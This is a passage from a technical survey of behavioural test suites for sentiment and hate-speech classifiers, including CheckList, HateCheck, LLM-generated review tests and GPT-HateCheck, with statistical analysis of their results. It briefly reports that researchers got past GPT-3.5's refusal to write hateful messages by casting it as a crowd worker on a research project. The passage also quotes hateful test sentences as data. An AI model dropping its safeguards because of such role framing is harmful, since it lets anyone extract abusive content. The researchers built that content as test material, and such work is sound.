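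BERT and RoBERTa differed by about two points in held-out accuracy (92.7% and 94.8%), but by 78 points on sentences that end in "but it wasn't" or similar words. Held-out results for negation would not have revealed this gap either, because BERT scored 91.5% and RoBERTa 93.9% on the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation. Most negations in movie reviews are evidently easier than the ones in the templates, which is the changed-inputs effect described earlier.

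Averaging the failure rates would not give a reliable overall score for each service, because the researchers chose to report tests with high failure rates. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on movie reviews from SST-2, which has no neutral cases. They still did better than the services on most of the tests without neutral cases, even though the companies listed social media as a use for their products. The researchers did not test linear classifiers or gradient-boosted trees, so we can't tell from the study how models that need less compute would have compared.

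The grid can also show differences in how a classifier treats groups of people. BERT labelled sentences of the form "I am a black woman" as negative whenever the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, but positive for Asian or straight. The commercial services correctly labelled all of these sentences neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that this shows only that the services pass a very simple test, not that they are fair.

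To see whether the method helps people find faults they would otherwise miss, the researchers spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team already had its own tests for negation and emojis. During the session, it thought of about 30 tests, implemented about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about.

In a controlled study, three groups of six people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a BERT model that detects whether two questions are duplicates.

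| Average per participant | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and template tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list of capabilities. Template tools multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but added less than one bug per person. With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but another person's ratings gave nearly the same totals.

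### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a larger suite for a single task, detecting hate speech. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to condemn it, so the suite tests whether a classifier makes this mistake.

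The final suite has 29 functionalities, 18 for hateful content and 11 for non-hateful content that resembles it. For example, it pairs "I love immigrants" with "I hate immigrants". The researchers wrote 3,901 cases, mostly by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, with five judging each case. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these cases and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

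HateCheck tested two commercial services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat, and two BERT models fine-tuned on different collections of tweets. The BERT models had held-out F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100, averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes.

| Accuracy on HateCheck | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
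| All cases | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| Hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Non-hateful cases | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

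A program that answered "hateful" every time would score 68.8%, the share of cases that are hateful, and both BERT models scored lower. SiftNinja scored 96% on negated hate, but this is weak evidence that it handles negation, since it labelled nearly everything non-hateful. A functionality's score is informative only alongside the score for similar cases with the opposite label.

HateCheck is weaker evidence than CheckList that models with high held-out scores can still fail, because held-out F1 scores of about 70 are not high. It is more useful for showing where models make errors. The two BERT models had almost equal held-out scores, but the one trained on the smaller collection got only 35% of template cases about women right, compared with 69–74% for each of the other groups. The other BERT model did worst on cases about disabled people, getting 37% right. The two models share an architecture,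 so the difference most likely comes from the training tweets.

Researchers will not be able to repeat the Perspective result after 31 December 2026, when the service closes (Jigsaw, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 241 papers that used or studied the service, reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. HateCheck's figures for Perspective therefore describe the service as it was in December 2020.

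### Newer classifiers on the same tests

LLMs now get most of these cases right. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four current models, from DeepSeek, GLM, Hy4 and MiniMax, on HateCheck in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. Calculated from the table above, balanced accuracy was about 56% and 57% for the BERT models and 69% for Perspective. The LLMs also scored between 91.7% and 94.8% on the reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, counting originals and edited versions together. That is a modest improvement, since BERT already averaged about 91% over the two with 19,000 training reviews. Both test sets have been public for years and may have been in the LLMs' training data.

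A high overall score can still hide a consistent failure. Wang and Song compared statements built from the same templates, identical except for the group they named. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, it described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the statement named another group. Adding HateCheck's own definition to the instructions, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

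Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about the definition of hate speech. All four LLMs failed on the same case 9.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. These shared errors were concentrated in abuse of individuals, which HateCheck labels non-hateful unless it concerns their membership of a protected group. A company whose rules forbid all abuse might prefer the LLMs' answer.

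Other results are less encouraging. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5 misclassified 77% to 94% of the HateCheck cases that quote hate to condemn it. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial services in 2024 with other datasets for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). The services still flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much speech that opposes hate. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur it was tested on.

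Negation also remains difficult outside classification. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent LLMs repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases where a negation should have changed it. A model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. These figures come from question answering, so they do not predict error rates on negated reviews.

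### What hand-written tests cost and what they miss

Editing long texts is slow. The crowd workers spent roughly five minutes on each review and received $0.65 for it. The whole project, which also included pairs of short sentences for another task, cost $10,778. The experts who wrote the IMDb contrast sets needed about 70 hours for 588 reviews, or seven minutes each. For HateCheck, annotators paid £16 an hour made around 19,500 label judgements, in addition to the interviews and the writing.

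Templates take much less work per case, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that users made a complete sentiment suite in a day. But the number of cases overstates how much a template suite tests. Many HateCheck functionalities have 140 cases, which come from 20 templates with seven group names each. If a classifier gets 80% right, the standard error for 140 independent cases is 3.4 percentage points. If the classifier always got all seven versions of a template right or all seven wrong, there would in effect be only 20 cases, and the standard error would be 8.9 points. The true figure is somewhere between, since the BERT models treated some groups differently. Adding more names or nouns to the slots does not test whether the classifier can handle sentences built differently.

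Tests written by people are also limited to what their writers think of. The Microsoft team tested hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implicit negations such as "I wish it was good", neither of which had occurred to CheckList's creators. A tester who thinks of a new kind of test may still need to program it. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) notes that CheckList's users must build new abstractions by hand for new testing requirements.

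Testers also leave out what they cannot label confidently. Röttger and colleagues started with 59 candidate functionalities and dropped those that needed conversational context or lacked broad agreement on the right answer, including humour. Their cases average nine words, and each isolates one kind of expression, whereas a real post may combine a joke, a slur and a quotation. They warn that passing a functional test shows only that one weakness is absent. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about contrast sets.

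A suite does not transfer easily to another language either. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the approach to Southeast Asian languages, in which recent LLMs are less reliable than the English results suggest. In one set of its results, DeepSeek recognised 79% of explicitly dehumanising statements but only 38% of implicit insults.

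These limits make it hard to say which of two suites is better. *Multilingual CheckList* (2022) proposes four measures: how many bugs a suite helps to find or fix, how varied its cases are, what it costs, and whether it is correct. Hand-written suites can do well on correctness, as HateCheck's five judgements per case show, but this takes more labour or reduces variety. Later projects such as GPT-HateCheck and SynthEval have an LLM write the sentences instead.

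## A controlled comparison of four classifiers on LLM-generated review tests

Li and colleagues compared all three families of classifier on the same test cases, which an LLM wrote from Amazon reviews. None of the studies with human-written tests had made this comparison. They trained logistic regression and LightGBM on TF-IDF features, and fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT.

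These were ordinary choices in 2024, but better classifiers now exist. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, trained classifiers on 10,000 reviews from another Amazon collection. Logistic regression classified 88.7% of held-out reviews correctly and DistilBERT 93.5%. Qwen3-8B, a fine-tuned LLM with eight billion parameters, reached 97.2%, and the larger Qwen3.6-27B reached 97.8% without any training for the task. The collection has been public for years, so the Qwen models' training data may include the reviews. The older comparison still matters because many developers use TF-IDF classifiers and small transformers to save money.

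### From reviews to test cases

Li and colleagues used reviews of books, music, videos, toys and mobile apps. They joined each review's headline to its text and discarded positive reviews until each label had a similar number. The 32,847 training reviews date from November 1995 to April 2014, the 7,016 validation reviews from the rest of 2014, and the 7,030 test reviews from January to August 2015. Splitting by date is stricter than splitting at random, because the classifiers have to handle products and slang that appeared after the training period.

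The pipeline begins by grouping the reviews by subject. A pretrained network called gtr-t5-large turns each review into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. UMAP compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions, and the k-means algorithm then divides the reviews into five groups by finding five central points and assigning each review to the nearest. The groups largely matched the product categories, even though the algorithm was not given them. The group about books was 97% book reviews, and the least uniform group was 87% mobile app reviews.

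The next step picks ten representative reviews from each group. The software samples up to 500 candidates per group and measures how closely each one's vocabulary matches the vocabulary of the group as a whole. Simply taking the closest matches produced near-copies, such as "Five Stars Great album" and "Great album Great album." To avoid this, Li and colleagues used maximal marginal relevance, which adds one review at a time and each time chooses

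$$\arg\max_{D_i \in R\setminus S}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\text{Sim}_1(D_i,Q) - \lambda \max_{D_j\in S}\text{Sim}_2(D_i,D_j)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the set of candidates, $S$ is the set of reviews already chosen, and $Q$ is the group's vocabulary. $\text{Sim}_1$ measures how similar a candidate is to the group, and $\text{Sim}_2$ measures how similar it is to a review already chosen. The diversity setting $\lambda$ was 0.5.

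Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.8 to the group and 0.9 to a review already chosen. Its score is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.05. A less typical candidate, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.2, scores 0.15 and is preferred. With $\lambda = 0$, the first candidate would have scored higher. Li and colleagues also kept each group's balance of labels, so a group with 40% positive reviews contributed four positive and six negative reviews.

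The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an LLM from Meta, then wrote the test cases. Its instructions were to act as an honest customer and extract several one-sentence reviews from the source review, each with a short summary of its subject. The prompt also included a worked example, which Llama had written earlier from a randomly chosen review. The example needed the same label as the source review, because otherwise its sentiment could carry over into the new cases.

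A complaint about an expensive Lego set became three similar cases, including "Tiny box for the price! Not worth it." Other cases are longer and less faithful to their source reviews. Llama produced four cases from a three-sentence review of an addictive Kindle game. One praises an intuitive interface that the customer never mentioned, and another has more than 30 words.

Li and colleagues call the cases minimum functionality tests, but unlike CheckList's, these don't target particular abilities such as negation. Each case expresses a clear opinion about some aspect of a product, and any negation in it is incidental. If a classifier gets a case wrong, the tester learns the subject of the case but not which ability failed.

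The simplest labelling method, copying the source review's label, goes wrong when a review contains both praise and criticism. A negative review of a well-made but overpriced toy might yield "The quality of the toy is pretty good!", which is positive. Li and colleagues therefore asked Llama to label each case as positive, negative or hard to decide, and then checked the answers by hand. They found only ten mislabelled cases, most with mixed sentiment, and removed them. Removing them made the labels more reliable but also made the suite easier than real reviews, in which mixed sentiment is common.

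Li and colleagues ran the whole process three times with different random seeds on the training reviews, and three times on the held-out reviews. Each run yielded about 200 cases. Merging the three held-out runs and deleting duplicates left 474 cases, which form the original suite. Llama then generated five paraphrases of each case, and Li and colleagues assumed that every paraphrase kept its label. The extended suite contains the original cases and their paraphrases, 2,825 in all.

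### Results

| Classifier | Held-out accuracy (7,030 reviews) | Original suite (474 cases) | Extended suite (2,825 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.83% | 86.44% | 82.44% |
| LightGBM | 91.66% | 80.30% | 74.73% |
| DistilBERT | 95.18% | 94.28% | 94.09% |
| BERT | 95.83% | 95.97% | 95.79% |
| Best minus worst | 4.2 points | 15.7 points | 21.1 points |

The two transformers did about as well on the generated cases as on real reviews, while the two TF-IDF classifiers did much worse. Logistic regression made 1.7 times as many mistakes as BERT on held-out reviews and 4.2 times as many on the extended suite.

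Li and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy hides a weakness in the TF-IDF classifiers, and that generated tests will help a lot in choosing a model. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs qualifying because the four classifiers rank in the same order in every column. A developer who wanted the most accurate one would pick BERT with or without the suite. The suite changes only the estimate of how much accuracy the developer would lose by choosing a classifier that needs less compute.

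Logistic regression classified 98.77% of the training reviews correctly, but only 88.85% of the cases that Llama wrote from them. The classifier had already seen the products and complaints in these reviews during training, so changes in what customers wrote about in 2015 can't explain most of the drop. The drop must come mainly from how Llama's sentences differ from whole reviews.

LightGBM's low scores may partly reflect its settings. Its accuracy was 91.38% on the training reviews and 91.66% on the held-out ones, whereas logistic regression fitted its training reviews almost perfectly. Boosted trees can usually fit training data much more closely with more or larger trees. Li and colleagues do not report the settings, so a better-tuned LightGBM might have scored higher on both tests. They also report only one trained version of each classifier.

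They then grouped the generated cases by subject to look for weak spots. The scores below are evidently for the extended suite built from training reviews, since they match its overall averages.

| Subject of the case | Logistic regression | LightGBM | DistilBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and film content | 84.6% | 74.0% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| Toy quality | 88.4% | 84.1% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
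| Music | 86.7% | 73.5% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Using apps and toys | 86.2% | 75.3% | 95.9% | 96.5% |

Only LightGBM's performance differed much between subjects. It did about 10 points better on toy quality than on the others. Even this difference may be chance, because the hundreds of cases for each subject come from far fewer source reviews.

### Sampling error when cases share a source

If the 474 cases were independent, the standard error of logistic regression's 86.44% would be

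$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8644 \times 0.1356}{474}} = 1.57\text{ percentage points}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 83.4% to 89.5%. (The four percentages in fact correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 472, not 474, so two cases may have dropped out. The difference is too small to matter.)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that this formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small test sets. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which still works well when a classifier gets nearly everything right. For logistic regression, the Wilson interval runs from 83.1% to 89.2%, so the choice of formula hardly matters with 474 cases.

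A larger problem is that the cases, like those built from HateCheck's templates, are not independent. Llama generated about four cases from each review, and these share the review's subject, label and often its vocabulary.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that corrects for this using the result on every case and a record of which cases belong together. Li and colleagues publish only totals, but an approximation is possible. Let $m$ be the number of cases per source review, and $\rho$ the correlation between a classifier's results on two cases from the same review. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the classifier always gets all of a review's cases right or all of them wrong. For groups of equal size, the standard error becomes

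$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of cases.

Nobody has measured $\rho$ for these cases, so the table assumes a value of 0.3. Miller's results for three LLM benchmarks suggest a plausible range. Correcting for groups multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, which has several questions about each passage, and by 3.05 on DROP, another reading test. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, it multiplied the error by 1.88. Given the sizes of the groups, these figures imply correlations of about 0.09, 0.54 and 0.28 respectively.

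The number of source reviews is also uncertain, because three runs with 50 reviews each could have used the same 50 each time or up to 150 different ones.

| Assumption | Cases per review | Standard error | 95% interval for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cases | not applicable | 1.6 points | 83.4% to 89.5% |
| 150 source reviews, correlation 0.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 points | 82.5% to 90.4% |
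| 50 source reviews, correlation 0.3 | 9.5 | 3.0 points | 80.6% to 92.2% |

With 150 source reviews and a correlation of 0.1 instead, the interval would be 83.0% to 89.8%. Therefore, the drop from the held-out accuracy of 92.83% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In the last row of the table, the suite is only as informative as 134 independent cases.

The held-out runs probably shared some source reviews. Merging these runs removed 122 of 596 cases (20%) as duplicates, while merging the runs on training reviews removed only 25 of 583 (4%). The held-out collection is less than a quarter the size of the training set, so different runs would be more likely to select the same reviews from it.

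The extended suite does not solve the problem, because adding paraphrases leaves the number of source reviews unchanged. If the suite's 2,825 cases were independent, the standard error for logistic regression would be 0.7 points. But with a correlation of 0.3 and 150 reviews, it could never fall below 1.7 points, however many paraphrases Llama wrote. A tester who wants a more precise score should use more source reviews.

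The separate runs offer a rough check on these assumptions.

| Classifier | Held-out reviews: run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Training reviews: run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.00% | 89.50% | 83.67% | 82.20% | 89.74% | 92.70% |
| LightGBM | 78.00% | 82.00% | 80.61% | 81.12% | 80.51% | 89.58% |
| DistilBERT | 94.50% | 97.00% | 94.28% | 98.96% | 93.85% | 97.92% |
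| BERT | 96.50% | 98.00% | 93.88% | 97.45% | 95.38% | 98.96% |

Across three runs, logistic regression's accuracy on cases from training reviews ranged over 10.5 points. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, compared with about 2.3 expected if the cases were independent. Cases from the same review tending to succeed or fail together would explain the extra variation, but three runs are too few to estimate the correlation. On cases from held-out reviews, the scores varied about as much as expected for independent cases, but if those runs shared source reviews, that would have reduced the variation.

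Li and colleagues suggest measuring a model's stability by the variation between runs, and note that the TF-IDF classifiers varied more than the transformers. Some of this difference would arise even if the classifiers were equally stable, because sampling error depends on accuracy. With 200 independent cases, the standard error is 2.5 points at 86% accuracy and 1.4 points at 96%. On the held-out runs, BERT's scores also covered a slightly wider range than LightGBM's.

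### BERT and DistilBERT are too close to separate

BERT classified eight more cases correctly than DistilBERT on the original suite, so its accuracy was 1.7 points higher. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference from −1.0 to +4.4 points, so the result does not establish that BERT is better.

That calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because both models answered the same cases. As Miller explains, comparing two models case by case usually gives a smaller standard error, since they tend to fail the same cases. BERT failed 19 cases and DistilBERT failed 27. An exact paired test, which depends on the cases that only one model failed, would find the difference significant at the usual 5% level only if DistilBERT's failures included at least 17 of BERT's 19. Li and colleagues do not report the overlap, and correlated cases would make the requirement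 stricter.

The ranking also varies between runs, with DistilBERT scoring slightly higher than BERT in the third held-out run and the first training run. The ordinary held-out set is better for comparing the two because it contains 7,030 different reviews. BERT led by 0.65 points on that set, with an interval from roughly zero to 1.3 points before pairing.

The 9.5-point gap between BERT and logistic regression on the original suite is much better supported. Even with the correlation of 0.3 and only 50 source reviews, the interval runs from 2.8 to 16.2 points.

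Testers could easily settle such questions by publishing each model's answer to each case and labelling each case with its source review. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, can then compute paired and grouped standard errors.

### Length, vocabulary and understanding

Li and colleagues argue that the generated cases are simple, so a good model should understand them and answer correctly. On this view, the TF-IDF classifiers score lower because they don't understand the cases. However, Llama's cases are also shorter than most reviews and use different words. Either difference could lower the score of a classifier based on word counts, for the reasons given in the theory section.

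Results in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) suggest that the shortness of the texts alone could account for much of the gap. Cunha and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on texts of the same kind, so there was no mismatch in length. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, averaged over the two classes.

| Collection | Average words | Logistic regression | BERT | Gap |
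|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, movie sentences | 19 | 79.1 | 91.5 | 12.4 |
| A second set of movie sentences | 21 | 77.0 | 87.4 | 10.4 |
| MPQA, short phrases with an opinion | 3 | 78.5 | 89.1 | 10.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 132 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 0.7 |

On human-written reviews, logistic regression almost matched BERT when the reviews were long but was more than 10 points behind on single sentences. The gap on Li and colleagues' original suite is about the same, at 9.5 points. These collections differ in subject as well as length, since one is about restaurants and other businesses and two are about movies. Still, it is unsurprising that logistic regression does worse than BERT on one-sentence reviews, whether a person or an LLM wrote them.

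Training on long texts and testing on short ones can further reduce accuracy. Amplayo, Lim and Hwang (2019), in *Text Length Adaptation in Sentiment Classification*, measured this effect on human-written reviews. They trained one version of each classifier on long reviews and another on short ones, then tested both on short reviews. Training on long reviews instead of short ones raised the error rate of a classifier based on word counts by 4.2 points for English movie reviews, 5.8 for restaurant reviews and 17.5 for Korean movie reviews. For a multilingual version of BERT, the increases were 5.3, 4.5 and 3.0 points, in the same order.

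In English, the mismatch lowered BERT's score about as much as the simpler classifier's. Li and colleagues' BERT did not lose any points on the original suite. The two results may differ because Amplayo and colleagues used only 1,600 training reviews, and Li and colleagues' training set included many very short reviews such as "Great album". With test sets of 400 reviews, differences of a point or two between classifiers could easily be due to chance. The experiment still shows that a mismatch in length can lower a word-count classifier's score by several points even when no LLM is involved.

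The paraphrases partly test the effect of vocabulary, because they are single sentences like the original cases and express roughly the same opinions in other words. Subtracting the original cases from the extended suite gives the approximate accuracy on the paraphrases alone.

| Classifier | Original cases | Paraphrases alone (calculated) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 81.6% | −4.8 points |
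| LightGBM | 80.3% | 73.6% | −6.7 points |
| DistilBERT | 94.3% | 94.1% | −0.2 points |
| BERT | 96.0% | 95.8% | −0.2 points |

Length can't easily explain this second drop, but one example suggests how wording could. Llama rewrote "Disappointing read with too much monotony." as "A lackluster reading experience with too much redundancy." The original contains "disappointing", which is common in negative reviews. In the rewrite, a TF-IDF classifier has to rely on "lackluster" and "redundancy", which are rarer and may have weak weights or none. Llama probably replaced obvious words with unusual ones more often than the reverse, since the original cases already used the obvious words.

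The same thing need not happen in other tasks. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had Llama paraphrase true and false news about COVID-19. Logistic regression on TF-IDF features fell from 91.3% to 89.0%, and BERT from 93.0% to 90.2%, so BERT lost slightly more. It is unclear whether they retrained the classifiers on paraphrased news. If they did, the classifiers could have learned the new wording, which would make the result less relevant to Li and colleagues' test.

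Failing to recognise "lackluster" is a real weakness, but it is narrower than failing to interpret sentences, and easier to fix. A developer could add one-sentence reviews with varied wording to the training data, without switching to a classifier that needs more compute. If the classifier instead fails because it ignores word order, more examples of the same kind would help much less. Li and colleagues' scores do not distinguish between these two causes, and because the study used a single collection of English reviews and a single LLM, the balance between them could differ with other reviews or another LLM.

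### Could wrong paraphrase labels explain the drop?

Li and colleagues checked the original labels by hand but assumed the paraphrases had the same labels. If Llama sometimes changed the sentiment, some correct predictions would count as mistakes.

Evidence on how often LLMs do this is mixed. Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, asked five LLMs to paraphrase texts from six collections, including two of reviews. After removing empty and garbled outputs, they checked half of the paraphrases by hand and found none that had changed the meaning or the label. The LLMs included a larger Llama 2 and a Mistral model about the size of the one Li and colleagues used. But when Das and Dodge used an automatic tool to score the sentiment of GPT's paraphrases on a scale from −1 to 1, about 7% differed from the original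 by more than 0.5. The tool makes mistakes of its own, though, and the texts were news items with no clear opinion to preserve.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain why logistic regression lost nearly 5 points on the paraphrases. If many labels were wrong, a model that classified the paraphrases correctly would also lose accuracy, but BERT lost only 0.2 points. BERT disagreed with 4.2% of the assumed labels, so roughly 4.2% at most could be wrong, unless BERT made mistakes on the same paraphrases as Llama.

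The paraphrases could also have served as invariance tests, but Li and colleagues report only accuracy. Accuracy would stay the same if paraphrasing turned ten correct predictions into errors and ten errors into correct predictions.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Llama's cases differ from whole reviews in both length and authorship. An experiment that varied these separately would need four test sets, all from the same held-out reviews.

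| | Whole review | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's wording | The ordinary held-out set | Sentences cut from the reviews and labelled by hand |
| Llama's wording | Reviews rewritten at full length | The generated cases |

Li and colleagues have results for the top left and bottom right. The most useful addition would be the top right, the customers' own sentences. If logistic regression also scored about 86% on those, the shortness of the texts would be enough to explain the drop, and Llama's wording would add little. If it stayed near 93%, length would explain little of the drop, and the wording would be the most likely cause. The fourth set, bottom left, would show whether the two effects reinforce each other, for example because an unfamiliar word matters more when there are only six others.

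Similar test sets already exist. *Contextual and Position-Aware Factorization Machines for Sentiment Classification* (2018) describes training classifiers on 2,000 whole Amazon reviews of mobile phones, averaging 90 words, and testing them on 1,000 hand-labelled snippets averaging 10 words. *Sentence-Level Sentiment Analysis of Financial News* (2019) reports using the same design for movie and restaurant reviews, with up to 60,000 training reviews. Repeating this design with Li and colleagues' four classifiers would require little more than labelling the new sentences by hand.

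The researchers should choose the customers' sentences at random from those with a clear sentiment, and match them to the Llama-generated cases for label and number of words. Otherwise any difference might arise because opinions in the generated cases tend to be blunt. They should also take only one sentence from each review, so that they don't have to assume a correlation between sentences from the same review. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error for an accuracy of 86% would then be 1.1 percentage points.

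A second step would be to retrain logistic regression with single sentences added to its training reviews. If its score on Llama's cases rose to nearly BERT's, the original training data would explain most of the gap, as it largely did for Kaushik and colleagues' SVM. If a large gap remained, the researchers could test word order directly with pairs such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good". These phrases contain the same words, so a classifier that counts single words must give both the same label.

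## Generated tests for hate speech, toxicity and sentiment

BERT did about as well on Li and colleagues' generated cases as on real reviews, but those cases were plain one-sentence opinions. Fine-tuned transformers do much worse when an LLM writes tests for particular abilities or helps researchers search for mistakes. They have the most trouble with revised opinions, some forms of negation, and hostile statements without slurs or swearing. Some projects favour test cases that a classifier appears to get wrong, so the scores need careful reading.

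### Writing cases for a named functionality

An early approach was to ask an LLM for more sentences like those in a hand-written suite. *TestAug* (Yang, Haque and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 the description of a CheckList test, such as a negative sentence with a negated positive word, and three of its cases. One case was "No one appreciates that airline", and GPT-3 added "No one appreciates that air traffic controller". Because "appreciates" occurs in both sentences, the software turns it into a slot for other positive verbs. The 292 seed sentences yielded 3,275 new ones, and the 29 templates yielded 1,441 more.

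Some of GPT-3's sentences did not fit the description, so two of the researchers marked samples as valid or invalid. For the tests with many invalid sentences, they trained a RoBERTa classifier on these labels to filter the rest. They left out hate speech because GPT-3 would not write profanity.

Two years later, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HATECHECK*, got past such refusals by telling GPT-3.5 that it was a crowd worker composing messages for a hate speech research project. Their suite covers 24 of HateCheck's 29 functionalities, leaving out the five about spelling variations. They wrote one instruction per functionality and changed only the name of the group and, where needed, a list of slurs. Sometimes HateCheck's definition was enough, but for harder functionalities they reworded the instruction or added an example from HateCheck. GPT-3.5 wrote about 40 messages for each combination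 of functionality and group, 5,874 in all.

An entailment model then checked whether each message fitted its functionality. Such a model takes a text and a hypothesis, and scores whether the text implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Jin and colleagues ignored the "neither" score and turned the other two into a probability that the hypothesis is true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_C}}$$

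Here $z_E$ is the score for implication and $z_C$ the score for contradiction. Each functionality has its own set of hypotheses, and a message must pass them all.

The rule for non-hateful statements that negate a hateful one has two main steps. An example of such a statement is GPT-3.5's message "Trans rights are not a threat to society."

1. The entailment model tests the hypothesis that the text contains a negation. The message passes.
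2. The software deletes the negation words, using a dictionary, which leaves "Trans rights are a threat to society." The entailment model tests the hypothesis that this shortened text contains hate speech against trans people. It does, so the suite keeps the original message with the label "non-hateful".

A further check requires the message to be about the named group. "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered" fails at step 1 because it contains no negation. The rule does not test whether the original message is hateful. "I don't care who hears me, trans rights are a threat to society" contains a negation and is still hateful without it, so it would pass both steps and receive the wrong label, although GPT-3.5 is unlikely to write such a sentence when told to avoid offence.

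The filter kept 4,731 messages, or 81%. The types it rejected most often included negated hateful statements, neutral statements about a group, and harmless words that resemble slurs. It kept 91% of the messages about Black people but 74% of those about women. Jin and colleagues developed their prompts using only messages about Black people, which may explain part of the difference.

To check the labels, three crowd workers rated how hateful each message was on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated only the messages about trans people and those without a protected target, 951 in total before filtering. Their average ratings agreed with the intended label for 91.48% of these messages and for 92.65% of those that passed the filter, so filtering improved the labels only slightly. It did more to remove messages that didn't test the intended functionality. An expert judged that 83.28% of messages tested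 it before filtering and 88.57% after. Crowd workers put the filtered figure at 78.57%, but their agreement with one another on this question was only slightly better than chance. Nobody measured these rates for the other six groups.

Some faults are easy to see. When Jin and colleagues asked for innocent words that look like a slur for trans people, one result was "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!" Another message calls for the eradication of heterosexuals. The suite labels it non-hateful on the grounds that heterosexuals are not a protected group, but many moderators would disagree.

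### Hostile statements without slurs

Jin and colleagues ran both HateCheck and the generated suite on HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained for abusive language. Its accuracy was lower on the generated suite for 13 functionalities and lower on HateCheck for 8. For the remaining 3, the scores differed by no more than three percentage points.

HateBERT tended to miss hate in the GPT-3.5 suite and to flag non-hateful text in HateCheck. It did worse on GPT-3.5's version of 10 of the 13 hateful functionalities, and on HateCheck's version of only one. The gap between the two versions reached about 30 points for hate phrased as a question, hate that negates a positive statement, and hate that appears in a later clause. HateBERT did worse on HateCheck's version of 7 of the 11 non-hateful functionalities.

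Many of the messages HateBERT missed are derogatory without being crude. One says women should look for a husband instead of pursuing an education and a career. HateCheck's templates for strong dislike or dehumanisation are blunter, and HateBERT classified over 90% of cases correctly for most functionalities of this kind.

The table shows HateBERT's average output, where 0 means non-hateful and 1 means hateful.

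| Correct label | HateCheck | GPT-HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
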